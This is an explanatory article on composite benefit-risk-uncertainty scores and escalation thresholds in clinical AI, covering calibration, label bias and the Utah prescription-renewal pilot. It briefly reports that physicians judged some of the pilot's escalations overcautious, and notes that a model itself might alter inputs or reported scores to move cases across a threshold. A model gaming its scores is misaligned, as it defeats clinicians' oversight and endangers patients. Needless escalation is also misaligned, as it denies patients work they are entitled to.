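# Composite utility scores with risk, benefit and uncertainty terms, and thresholds that send clinical decisions to human review

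## What these scores are and what their designer has to decide

A composite utility function is a formula that combines several considerations about an action into one number, so that a person or program can compare actions. Some clinical AI systems calculate this number for each possible next action, such as renewing a prescription or raising an alarm on a ward, and use it to determine whether to act alone. When the number falls on the wrong side of a set value, the decision goes to a human. Engineers call this handover escalation and the set value the escalation threshold.

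The general form has three terms:

U(a) = w_B × benefit(a) − w_R × risk(a) − w_U × uncertainty(a)

The utility of an action *a*, written U(a), is its expected benefit times one weight, minus its risk times a second weight, minus the model's uncertainty about the action times a third. If U(a) clears the threshold, the system acts; otherwise it hands the case to a human reviewer. The weights set how much each term counts relative to the others, but a term's influence also depends on how much it varies. A heavy weight on a term that hardly differs between patients has little effect on how their scores differ. Designers therefore usually normalise the terms first, rescaling each to a common range, mostly 0 to 1.

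*Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for surgical wards that adds up concern instead of utility, so a high score triggers a call for help. Instability and urgency each carry a weight of 0.4, and loss of reserve (an abnormal mental state or falling urine output) carries 0.2. The agent continues conservative care below 0.4, steps up vigilance from 0.4, and escalates from 0.6. In the simplest version, which has no memory of earlier hours, a patient whose only abnormality is low blood pressure scores 0.28. Adding low oxygen saturation raises the score to 0.52, and also adding fast breathing raises it to 0.68, enough to escalate. By design, no single abnormality reaches 0.6, because ward staff usually call for help over combinations of abnormalities.

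That ability to catch an accumulation of moderate concerns is the main argument for a single number. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which job roles an organisation should automate, gives an example from outside medicine. A role that scores 0.65 on each of four risks passes every separate limit of 0.70, but its weighted average of 0.65 exceeds the composite limit of 0.60, so the protocol keeps a human involved. Adding terms together also has a drawback, because a large enough benefit can offset a grave risk. Designers guard against this with hard limits that no benefit elsewhere in the score can outweigh. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, give the example of a coded check that forbids a potassium prescription when the patient's blood potassium exceeds 5.5 mEq/L, whatever the model recommends.

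In Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha's *CURE-AI* (2026), a design blueprint with no working system, the system multiplies its uncertainty by the clinical risk of the decision instead of adding the two, and defers to a human when the product passes a safety limit. The same uncertainty therefore counts for more when the risk is higher, whereas in the three-term sum it lowers the score by the same amount for an antihistamine as for a blood thinner. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026), written for business systems, comes closer to the general form. It lets the system go ahead only if expected benefit minus expected harm exceeds the cost of a qualified review and the sources behind the answer carry enough authority.

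### The renewal example

An imaginary assistant handles requests to renew prescriptions for long-term drugs. It can renew, decline, or pass the request to a clinician. The invented scores are +1 for a correct renewal, −20 for a harmful one, 0 for declining, and −0.3 for a clinician's review.

Only the ratios between the scores matter, because the unit is arbitrary. One harmful renewal cancels out twenty correct ones, and a review offsets a little under a third of the benefit of a correct renewal. The −20 applies equally to every harm, from a spell of dizziness to a fatal bleed. The zero for declining is probably the least realistic of the four scores, because a patient who is refused a renewal may stop taking the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that associates some 125,000 deaths a year in the United States with patients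 not taking their medicines.

Utah began piloting a real counterpart in January 2026. Software from the company Doctronic processes 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The pilot covers about 190 common maintenance drugs and excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. According to the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner must still authorise every request in the first phase. The software works from a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. As the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out, such a record does not reliably include recent kidney tests, blood-pressure trends, a new pregnancy or a hospital discharge note, any of which could make a routine renewal harmful.

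### The basic concepts

Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a renewal has a 2% chance of doing harm, its expected utility is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.58. At 5% it is −0.05, slightly worse than declining. Even at 0.58, renewing may be worse than sending the request to a clinician, depending on the burden of the review and how reliably it detects harmful renewals. The threshold for review is set by comparing these two options.

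This sum matches the first two terms of the general formula. The benefit is the probability of a correct renewal, with a weight of 1, and the risk is the probability of harm, with a weight of 20. The sum has no third term for uncertainty. Probabilities already account for chance, so a designer who also subtracts an uncertainty term needs a reason. The usual reason is that the 2% may itself be wrong.

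There are two kinds of uncertainty to keep apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned or been told, and more information could reduce it. For example, an assistant may see a request for metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, but no recent creatinine result, which a blood test would supply. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself and remains however good the model is. For example, two patients with identical records may take the same blood thinner, and only one may bleed. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses "aleatoric" a little differently, for cases in which several treatments have good evidence and the literature does not clearly favour one. On either usage, the distinction matters in practice because another test makes sense for the patient on metformin but would not help the patient on the blood thinner whose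 record is already complete.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among renewals that the assistant rates at a 2% chance of harm, about two in a hundred should turn out harmful. If four do, the true expected utility of those renewals is 0.16 instead of 0.58, and the threshold is letting through cases that its designer did not mean to pass. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, notes that calibration matters particularly when a system's confidence triggers escalation. LaRocco and colleagues cite earlier work which found that neural networks were systematically miscalibrated and language models were overconfident.

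A trigger's sensitivity is the share of cases needing a human that it escalates; the rest are missed escalations. Its specificity is the share of cases not needing a human that it doesn't escalate; the rest are unnecessary escalations. The Utah pilot's results allow a rough estimate of both. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. Out of 100 requests, then, about 26 needed a human in the physicians' judgment, and the software escalated 19 of them, a sensitivity of about 75%. The other 74 or so did not need a human, and the software recommended renewal for about 66 of them, a specificity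 of about 88%.

The first of those figures is uncertain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the renewals the first had not approved, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If only the remaining 3% of recommended renewals count as missed, sensitivity rises to about 90%. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A physician's wish for another laboratory result is also only a rough measure of danger to the patient.

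### Where the parts come from

The oldest ingredient is clinical decision analysis, which dates from the 1950s. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes its central idea as separating the probability of an outcome from its utility, the value that someone places on it. The paper gives the example of a 14-year-old boy who is short for no known reason and whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The doctor may weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against little or no gain in height, while the boy may think even a possible 2 cm is worth the trouble. The insurer and the drug maker may each have a different view. Better data would improve the probability estimates but would not resolve this disagreement about utility.

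The weighted sum over several criteria comes from drug regulators. In multi-criteria decision analysis, experts score each option on each criterion, weight the criteria, add up the results and then vary the inputs to see whether the result changes. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities* (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022) describes two cases. When the maker of a human papillomavirus vaccine asked the European Medicines Agency to add the prevention of anal cancer to its approved uses, vaccination scored 66 points in the maker's model and no vaccination scored 46, and varying the inputs changed little. The US Food and Drug Administration first used the method on ticagrelor, a drug against blood clots, with six criteria running from cardiovascular death to major bleeds and a group of experts to set the weights. Each analysis supported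 one decision about a whole population, and people were there to question every number, whereas a renewal assistant applies its weights thousands of times with nobody present.

Early-warning scores came from hospital wards. They add points for abnormal vital signs and alert a clinician when the total passes a cut-off. Zikos and colleagues suggest one of these, the Modified Early Warning Score, as a possible measure of clinical risk in their own rule. Crossing a threshold only alerts staff, who may be slow to respond. Studies of continuous monitoring on surgical wards, cited by Subaharan and colleagues, found median times of more than 100 minutes before staff acknowledged an alert.

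Pattern recognition added the reject option, now called selective classification, in which a classifier leaves its least certain cases unlabeled. *Careful Judge* (2026) points out that the classical version never improves the underlying model, so if the model is biased or uncertain and the tolerance for risk is small, the system may escalate every query. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* applies a version of this idea to medicine by sending humans a "gray zone" of cases that a model can neither rule in nor rule out reliably. A hospital sets any two of three quantities (reliability in ruling in, reliability in ruling out, and the share of cases that staff must review), and the framework calculates the best achievable value of the third.

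Language-model agents have combined these pieces since 2025, because software that can send a prescription to a pharmacy needs a rule for when not to send one. Older medical models often had no such rule. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that four widely cited models already in medical use had no way to abstain. In their own survey of 136 US prescribing clinicians, a majority would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system escalated cases based on its confidence. Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was highest for refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients, at 23.5%, and was 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk refills.

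### The designer's decisions

The designer of such a rule has to make six decisions in order, because each one limits the next. The first is to choose the terms, which means deciding what counts as benefit, what counts as harm, and which harms to treat as hard limits outside the sum. For patients on certain blood thinners, for example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed unweighted questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new interacting drugs, and recent or planned procedures. A single yes would send the request to a physician.

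The designer must next decide how to measure uncertainty and whether it lowers the score, triggers escalation by itself or prompts a request for the missing information. The designer then has to choose the weights and decide whose values they should express. Subaharan and colleagues describe their weights for individual vital signs as heuristic and did not tune them to any outcome.

The threshold is the fourth decision. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on ovarian and reproductive health, recommends stating what happens above and below a threshold, how many errors of each kind are acceptable, and whether the resulting action is reversible. The designer then tests the rule before any patient depends on it.

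Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system is in use. After physicians found some escalations overcautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, which would change the rule while it is in use. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Utah had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list.

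A standing objection to these rules is that the weights are arbitrary, and that another set, just as easy to defend, would send different patients to a clinician. Another is that the rules can be gamed. Once a threshold determines who gets a quick answer and who waits for review, patients, staff, vendors or the model itself may change the inputs or the reported score to move a case across it, without any change in the patient's actual risk.

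## Defining the risk and benefit terms and combining them

A designer has to define the terms of a composite score before weighting them. This means listing the actions the system can take and the possible outcomes of each, estimating how likely and how severe each outcome is, removing overlaps, and putting the terms on one scale. The European Medicines Agency judges medicines in much the same order. In the framework that Chisholm and colleagues describe, assessors state the problem and the objectives, list the options, set out how each option performs, and then balance favourable effects against unfavourable ones.

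### Actions, outcomes and severity

A score can rank only the actions it is given. A real service might renew a prescription, decline it, refer the case to a clinician, or offer a 30-day renewal while the patient has a blood test. The 30-day renewal could be the best choice for someone on metformin with no recent kidney result, but no choice of weights will select it if it isn't on the list.

Each action then needs a list of outcomes. For the expected utility to be correct, the outcomes must not overlap and must cover every case. The example meets this condition with two outcomes, because a renewal is either correct or harmful.

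The single score for harm is cruder, because it works as an average only while the mix of mild and serious harms stays the same. Suppose nine in ten of a drug's harms are mild and score −10, and the tenth is serious and scores −110. The average is −20, and a 2% chance of harm gives the earlier expected utility of 0.58. With a blood thinner, half the harms might be serious. The average harm is then −60, and the same 2% chance gives 0.98 − 0.02 × 60, or −0.22, which makes renewing the blood thinner worse than declining.

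Severity and probability also need separate estimates, as in clinical decision analysis. A combined rating such as "high risk" doesn't show which of the two the rater had in mind, and nobody can check it against observed frequencies.

### Choosing the outcome to predict

A model learns to predict a label, which is a value recorded in its training data. The label is often a stand-in for what the designer cares about, and the difference between the two can bias the risk term before anyone sets a weight.

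The standard example is an algorithm widely used in American health care to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. It used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined it at one academic medical centre. *Digital health promotion* reports that the algorithm gave sicker Black patients the same risk level as White patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm therefore underestimated their need. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm, which, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible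 AI in healthcare*, predicted risk more fairly and more accurately.

The study covered one algorithm at one centre and cautions that its findings might not apply elsewhere. But any algorithm that predicts cost could do so perfectly and still rank patients wrongly by need, and a calibration test that uses cost as the outcome will not reveal the error.

The renewal assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it learns from past renewals, which are labeled harmful if a clinician stopped the drug within 90 days because of a side effect. Renewals for patients who rarely see a clinician will rarely get that label, even when the drug harms them. If renewals harm 5% of these patients but only two in five of those harms are labeled, the model learns a risk of 2% and gives each of their renewals an expected utility of 0.58, when the true figure is −0.05.

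A heavier weight on risk would not fix this, because it would lower scores more for patients with complete records than for patients whose harms went unrecorded. The designer needs a better label, or at least a second measure of harm that depends less on access to care. The designer can then compare that measure between groups of patients with equal scores. A similar check revealed the flaw in the care-management algorithm.

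### Counting each harm once

Double counting usually happens when a list of harms includes both an event and its consequence. Suppose the designer of the renewal assistant lists "bleeding", with a probability of 2%, and "hospital admission", with a probability of 1%, and scores each at −20. If all the admissions are for bleeding, the sum counts three harms per hundred renewals when only two patients were harmed, and the expected utility falls from 0.58 to 0.38. The designer can avoid this by splitting the list into outcomes that cannot both happen, such as bleeding without admission and bleeding with admission, and giving the second a lower score if admission makes the harm worse.

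The US Food and Drug Administration's model for ticagrelor shows why overlapping harms need careful definitions. Chisholm and colleagues list its six criteria as cardiovascular death, heart attack, ischaemic stroke, fatal bleeding, bleeding inside the skull, and other major bleeding. The word "other" separates the last criterion from the two before it. But a fatal bleed inside the skull fits both "fatal bleeding" and "bleeding inside the skull", so the full definitions must specify which one it counts under.

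Overlap is harder to spot when a benefit of one action is also counted as a harm of another. A designer might score renewing at +1 because treatment continues and declining at −1 because treatment stops. Both scores are for the same month of treatment, so the difference between the two actions is 2 instead of 1. The renewal example avoids this by scoring declining at 0. Overlap also occurs when the benefit term already has side effects subtracted, as in an estimate of "net benefit", and the formula then subtracts risk again.

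### Putting the terms on one scale

The terms are measured in different units, such as probabilities, points on a ward score, and days since the last blood test. For the vaccine assessment described earlier, the analysts converted each benefit and risk linearly to a preference value between 0 and 100, then weighted the criteria so that one unit had the same value on every scale. The conversion involves two choices that change results.

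The endpoints of a term's scale affect how much the term influences the score. A term that could run from 0 to 100 but stays between 1 and 10 in real patients uses about a tenth of its scale, so it has about a tenth of the influence its weight suggests. Rescaling the term to the range seen in patients fixes this but ties the formula to those patients. If the assistant later serves an older population, the endpoints may need to change, which would change what the weights mean.

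The other choice is the shape of the scale. A straight line gives equal steps equal value, which may not match anybody's preferences. Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, addressed this problem for dose-finding trials, in which researchers look for a dose of a new cancer drug that works without doing too much harm. They took a response rate of 50%, the rate they expected from standard care, as a reference point and weighted shortfalls below it twice as heavily as gains above it. On their scale, raising the response rate from 30% to 50% is worth twice as much as raising it from 50% to 70%.

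In one scenario, the best dose was chosen in 55% of simulated trials with the curved scale and 29% with straight lines. In another, the figures were 31% with the curved scale and 39% with straight lines. The researchers set the curves themselves instead of eliciting them from clinicians.

### A surgical priority formula, term by term

A recent published formula shows how much these choices matter. Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, propose a set of six language-model agents that follow heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation. The agents can disagree. One may request an urgent heart scan while another, which manages resources, marks the scan as low priority. A supervising agent then calculates a priority for each competing request:

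P = 0.40 × acuity + 0.15 × waiting + 0.20 × complications + 0.15 × phase + 0.10 × trajectory

acuity = 0.5 × deterioration risk + 0.3 × NEWS2/20 + 0.2 × EuroSCORE/100

Deterioration risk is a model's prediction for the next six hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. NEWS2 is a bedside early-warning score with a maximum of 20. EuroSCORE II is a preoperative estimate of the percentage risk of dying from heart surgery. The other terms run from 0 to 1, like deterioration risk, as the table shows.

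| Term | How the formula calculates it | Most it can add to P |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity | weighted sum of three risk scores | 0.40 |
| Waiting | time since last assessment, divided by a maximum for the phase of care | 0.15 |
| Complications | 0.1 to 0.4 for each recorded event, capped at 1 | 0.20 |
| Phase | 0 before surgery, up to 0.9 during it and in the first 24 hours after | 0.135 |
| Trajectory | recent rise in deterioration risk | 0.10 |

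If two priorities differ by more than 0.05, the higher one automatically takes precedence. Otherwise, the supervising agent reasons about the conflict and calls a clinician if its confidence stays too low.

The EuroSCORE term has a stated weight of 0.2 within acuity, but it has little practical effect because the score is divided by 100. This puts the top of the scale at certain death, and surgeons would rarely operate on a patient whose risk was close to that. A patient with a score of 10 has ten times the predicted risk of death of a patient with a score of 1, yet their acuity differs by only 0.018 (0.2 × 9/100). A single extra point on NEWS2 adds almost as much, 0.015. In the full formula, the EuroSCORE difference shrinks to 0.0072, which is below the 0.01 margin at which the design treats two patients as tied. If the scale ended at 20 instead of 100, the same difference in scores would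 change acuity by 0.09.

The paper's second scenario omits the normalisation step when calculating the trajectory term. The paper defines this term as the average rise in deterioration risk per prediction cycle over the last two cycles, scaled from 0 to 1, with any rise of 0.15 or more counting as 1. In the scenario, a patient's risk climbs from 0.42 to 0.57 to 0.71, an average rise of 0.145 per cycle. The normalised value is 0.145/0.15, or about 0.97, so with a weight of 0.10 the term should add about 0.097 to the priority. The paper reports 0.0145, which is the raw rise times the weight.

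The fourth scenario, the dispute over a heart scan, contains the same error. The rise of 0.18 exceeds 0.15 and so counts as 1, which means the term should add 0.10, but the paper reports 0.018. One passage describes the 0.18 as a rise "over two cycles", and if that means the total, the term should add 0.06. Either value exceeds the 0.05 margin for automatic resolution, so against an otherwise equal request the trajectory term alone could be enough to resolve the dispute without a clinician. At 0.018, other terms would have to supply the rest of the lead. A programmer who copied the worked examples would therefore build a different system from one who followed the definitions.

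Normalisation also affects the waiting term, which divides the time since the last assessment by a maximum of 480 minutes in intensive care and 360 minutes on the ward. After three hours without an assessment, an intensive-care patient has a waiting score of 0.375 and a ward patient has 0.5. The ward patient gains priority faster from waiting because of a judgement about patients that is built into the maximum times and does not appear in the weights.

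Several terms also overlap. Deterioration risk enters through both acuity and trajectory, because a patient whose risk is rising fast needs attention sooner than one whose risk is equally high but steady. But both terms rely on the same prediction, so an error in it affects both. The paper describes a jump in predicted risk from 0.3 to 0.9 without any change in vital signs as a likely sensor fault, which the monitoring agent should catch. If the agent missed it, the jump would add 0.12 through acuity and 0.10 through trajectory, together more than four times the margin for automatic resolution. The complications term also lists respiratory failure and re-intubation as separate events, so a patient who goes back on a ventilator because of respiratory failure can count twice.

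Pylarinou and colleagues justify the five main weights in one sentence. They write that acuity comes first in surgical care and that waiting matters less there than in an emergency department, where the earlier version of the formula ranked patients in a queue. They give no reason for the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 within acuity. The paper presents a design without a clinical trial, and its scenarios are worked examples that were not run in software. The faults in the arithmetic have therefore harmed nobody, and anyone building the system could correct them with a few changes.

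### Sum, product and hard limit

Once the terms are sound, the designer has to choose how to combine them, and the choice can reverse a ranking. For example, treatment A might have a benefit of 0.9 and a risk of 0.6, and treatment B a benefit of 0.6 and a risk of 0.2, all on scales from 0 to 1.

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 0.6 × benefit − 0.4 × risk | 0.30 | 0.28 | A |
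| Product: benefit × (1 − risk) | 0.36 | 0.48 | B |
| Hard limit: risk no higher than 0.5 | excluded | allowed | B |

The three rules differ in how much they let a gain on one term make up for a loss on another, which decision analysts call compensation. The sum allows full compensation at a fixed rate. If the risk of either treatment rose by 0.1, an extra 0.067 of benefit would restore its score, however high the risk already was.

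With the product, the benefit needed to offset added risk depends on the starting point. If B's risk rose from 0.2 to 0.3, its benefit would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.69 to keep the score at 0.48. If A's risk rose from 0.6 to 0.7, its benefit would have to reach 1.2, which exceeds the scale's maximum. Under the hard limit, no benefit can offset a risk above 0.5. The limit does not rank the actions that pass it, so designers usually apply it first and then use a sum or a product to rank those actions.

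Weights also work differently in a product. Multiplying benefit by 0.6 multiplies every action's score by 0.6 and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make one factor count for more, the designer has to raise it to a power.

In *CUES*, Alqudah and Moussavi (2026) use a product to score clinical prediction models rather than actions for a patient. They score a model from 0 to 1 on calibration, clinical utility, equity between patient groups, and stability when the data change, then multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. They rejected the ordinary average because it can mask a severe weakness. A model with 0.9 on three components and 0.1 on the last would average 0.70, but its CUES score is 0.52, and a zero on any component would make the whole score zero. They also considered using only the lowest component score but found this too strict. By default, they weight the components equally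 unless the application calls for different priorities.

The terms can still overlap when they are multiplied, however. CUES measures equity by comparing utility between groups of patients, and stability by dividing the spread of utility across resampled data by average utility. Low utility can therefore reduce both the utility and stability scores, while a model with equally low utility for two groups gets the full equity score.

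### When a sum is justified

Expected utility can always add across mutually exclusive outcomes, as in the renewal example. This follows from the basic axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.

A weighted sum of benefit and risk often adds different features of the same outcome, such as how well a drug controlled pain and how drowsy it made the patient. This requires the further assumption that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the other, but pain relief may be worth less to a patient who can't stay awake. The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for adding features this way in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and Hall and colleagues apply them to efficacy and toxicity.

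The weaker condition is mutual utility independence. Someone's choices between gambles on efficacy must not depend on the level of toxicity, as long as that level is the same in both gambles, and the same must hold with the two reversed. If so, the joint utility takes this form:

u = k_E × u_E + k_T × u_T + k_ET × u_E × u_T

Here u_E is the utility of the drug's efficacy, and u_T is the utility of its toxicity, so u_T is highest when toxicity is low. Both run from 0 to 1, and the three constants add up to 1. The last term is an interaction. When it is positive, a gain in efficacy adds more utility at low toxicity than at high toxicity.

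A plain sum also requires additive independence, which makes the interaction term zero. A pair of gambles can test for it. In the first, a patient has an even chance of the best result (the drug works and does no harm) or the worst (it fails and does harm). In the second, the patient has an even chance of a drug that works but does harm or one that fails but does no harm. In both gambles, the drug works half the time and does harm half the time, so someone whose preferences fit a sum should be indifferent between them. If someone prefers one gamble, the utility function for their preferences needs the interaction term.

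Hall and colleagues set k_E at 0.25, k_T at 0.15 and the interaction at 0.60, which gives the first gamble an expected utility of 0.50 and the second 0.20. The utility is therefore far from additive. The strong interaction fits what clinicians told them during the design of a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The clinicians said that further gains in efficacy were worth little when toxicity was high.

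Both simple rules are special cases of this formula, which becomes a sum without the interaction term and the product benefit × (1 − risk) with only that term. The values that Hall and colleagues chose lie between the two. With linear scales, those values give scores of about 0.50 for treatment A and 0.56 for treatment B.

Adding benefit and harm is good enough for the renewal assistant because its penalty for harm is so large. If a patient's blood pressure stays under control but the drug causes a fall, the sum is −19 instead of −20, which would hardly affect any decision. The method of combining them matters much more when benefit and harm are of similar size, as they often are in cancer treatment.

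### Whether hard limits belong outside the score

Dose-finding trials usually add separate limits to the utility function, such as a minimum efficacy and a maximum toxicity. Hall and colleagues object that these limits are ad hoc repairs for utility functions that are too simple. They argue that a function that properly described clinicians' preferences would rule out unethical doses without separate limits.

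One of their own simulated scenarios gives a reason for caution. The lowest dose works in 55% of patients and causes serious toxicity in 35%, while the highest works in 90% and causes serious toxicity in 51%. Separate limits of at least 50% efficacy and at most 40% toxicity allow only the lowest dose. A single limit on total utility, set at the utility of a dose with 50% efficacy and 35% toxicity, allows all four doses in the scenario because the high efficacy compensates for the harm. In simulated trials using the curved scales, roughly a third still recommended the highest dose under separate limits, and about 41% did under the single limit.

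The separate limits failed so often because they depended on estimates. Each trial had at most 45 patients, and the design excluded a dose only after collecting strong enough evidence against it. A hard limit on a measured fact, such as a potassium level above 5.5 mEq/L, is less affected by this problem than a hard limit on a predicted risk, which is subject to the prediction's errors, including any bias from its label. Hard limits for an automated prescriber are therefore best based on facts that the system can read from a record or ask the patient about.

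Whatever formula the designer chooses, clinicians can check it by comparing cases that it scores equally. Hall and colleagues found a fault in an established trial design this way. The design used lines through combinations of efficacy and toxicity that were supposed to be equally desirable, but when the myeloma team compared two points on the same line, they strongly preferred one. In the renewal example, an ordinary drug with a 2% chance of harm and an average harm of −20 scores 0.58, and so does the blood thinner with about a 0.7% chance of harm and an average harm of −60. If clinicians would readily renew one and hesitate over the other, either the severity scores or the form of the sum needs to change.

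## Measuring model uncertainty and deciding what it should change

Unlike benefit and harm, the uncertainty in the general formula's third term does not happen to a patient. Whether it belongs in the score depends partly on what the uncertainty value measures.

### How the number is obtained

One method is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. Suppose five models predict that the risk of harm from a renewal is 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 12%. The average is 4%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also about 4 percentage points. Predictions tend to differ more where training data were thin, so the spread mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty. It doesn't reveal errors the models share. For patients who rarely see a clinician, five models trained on the same incomplete labels could all predict a 2% risk when the true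 risk was 5%.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single model. The software runs the same case many times, randomly switching off some of the network's units on each run, and measures how much the prediction changes. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, applied this to a model that detects eight findings on chest X-rays, with 30 runs per image and a dropout rate of 10%. During training, the spread fell at first, then rose as the model began to overfit, meaning it was learning quirks of its training images and doing worse on new ones. The spread rose even while the predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. Its size also depends on the dropout rate, so a spread of 0.04 may not mean the same thing in different systems.

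Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible outcomes. The designer takes past cases with known outcomes, measures how badly each true outcome fitted the model's prediction, and finds the cut-off that would have kept, say, 95% of the true outcomes. For a new patient, the set contains every outcome within that cut-off. One chest X-ray might produce the set "pneumonia" and another "pneumonia or COVID-19", and the larger set indicates more uncertainty. If new patients resemble the past ones, the sets will contain the true outcome at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor.

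That guarantee is an average over all patients. Coverage of 95% could mean 98% for nine-tenths of patients and 68% for the remaining tenth. Rare harms make the problem worse. If 2% of renewals do harm, an assistant could give every patient a set containing only "no harm", be right 98% of the time, and still exceed its target. The designer would have to set a separate requirement for adequate coverage among harmful renewals.

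A language model can also state its confidence as a number. This takes almost no extra computation and works with commercial models that don't disclose their internal probabilities, but the number may not match how often the model is right. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

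Stated confidence scored between 0.52 and 0.69. Measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words scored between 0.47 and 0.66. Another option is to run the model repeatedly and check whether its answers agree, but Oh and colleagues consider that this requires too much computation for agents that take many steps.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a designer groups cases by predicted risk and counts the harms in each group. This check needs many cases when harms are rare. Among 100 renewals with a true risk of 2%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from zero to five harms, so the check could not distinguish 2% from 4%. Among 1,000 renewals, a 2% risk would usually produce about 11 to 29 harms, whereas a 4% risk would produce about 40.

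The Brier score, a common summary measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, but almost any forecast of a rare event gets a low score. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of training language models on hospital discharge notes to predict outcomes such as death. The system averages the predictions of 32 small classifiers, and its training penalises confident mistakes and pulls each prediction towards the event rate among similar patients. For death within seven days of discharge, CURA had a Brier score of 0.015, compared with 0.032 for standard training, 0.029 for an ensemble of models and 0.034 for dropout.

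But only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, so a forecast of 0.88% for everyone would have a Brier score of about 0.009, which is better than CURA's. A constant forecast would also beat CURA on the other four outcomes in the main experiment. CURA ranks patients well by their risk of death within seven days (AUROC 0.89), so the problem is probably the size of its probabilities. Wang and colleagues used a class-weighted training method, which usually gives rare outcomes extra weight and so inflates predicted risks. A formula that multiplied an inflated risk by −20 would overstate the expected harm, so a designer would have to recalibrate the model first.

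An agent that works in several steps also needs a check on its confidence in the whole task, because calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how often the task succeeds. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each right 90% of the time, and states 90% confidence in each. The task succeeds 90% of the time if both errors always fall in the same cases, but 80% if they never do. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point about calibration in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict better than a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task.

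### Why expected utility has no uncertainty term

Even a good measure of uncertainty doesn't automatically belong in the score. If *p* is the probability that a renewal does harm, the renewal's expected utility is (1 − p) × 1 − p × 20, or 1 − 21p. Because this is linear in *p*, only the average of *p* matters when *p* is itself uncertain. Renewing is better than declining whenever that average is below 1/21, or about 4.8%.

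Suppose Patient A's risk of harm is known to be 0.04. Patient B's risk is 0 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, which also averages 0.04. Renewing has an expected utility of 0.16 for both. About four in every 100 patients like A would come to harm, and so would about four in every 100 like B. Lowering B's score because of the uncertainty would count the possible high risk twice, since the average already includes it.

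This follows from a general result restated in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025). If a model's forecasts are calibrated, someone who wants the highest expected utility can do no better with them than to act as if they were correct.

### What a review can reveal

The uncertainty about B's risk starts to matter once a clinician can review the case. Suppose the review reveals only B's risk. With probability 0.8 the risk is 0, and the clinician renews for a utility of 1. With probability 0.2 the risk is 0.2, and renewing would have a utility of −3.2, so the clinician declines for a utility of 0. The expected utility with review is therefore 0.8, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.3 for the review, compared with 0.16 for renewing automatically.

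For A, the clinician learns nothing new and renews anyway, so the review reduces the expected utility from 0.16 to −0.14. The value of information, as decision analysts call it, is the improvement in expected utility before subtracting the burden of the review. It is 0.64 for B and zero for A, even though the assistant calculates the same expected utility for both renewals.

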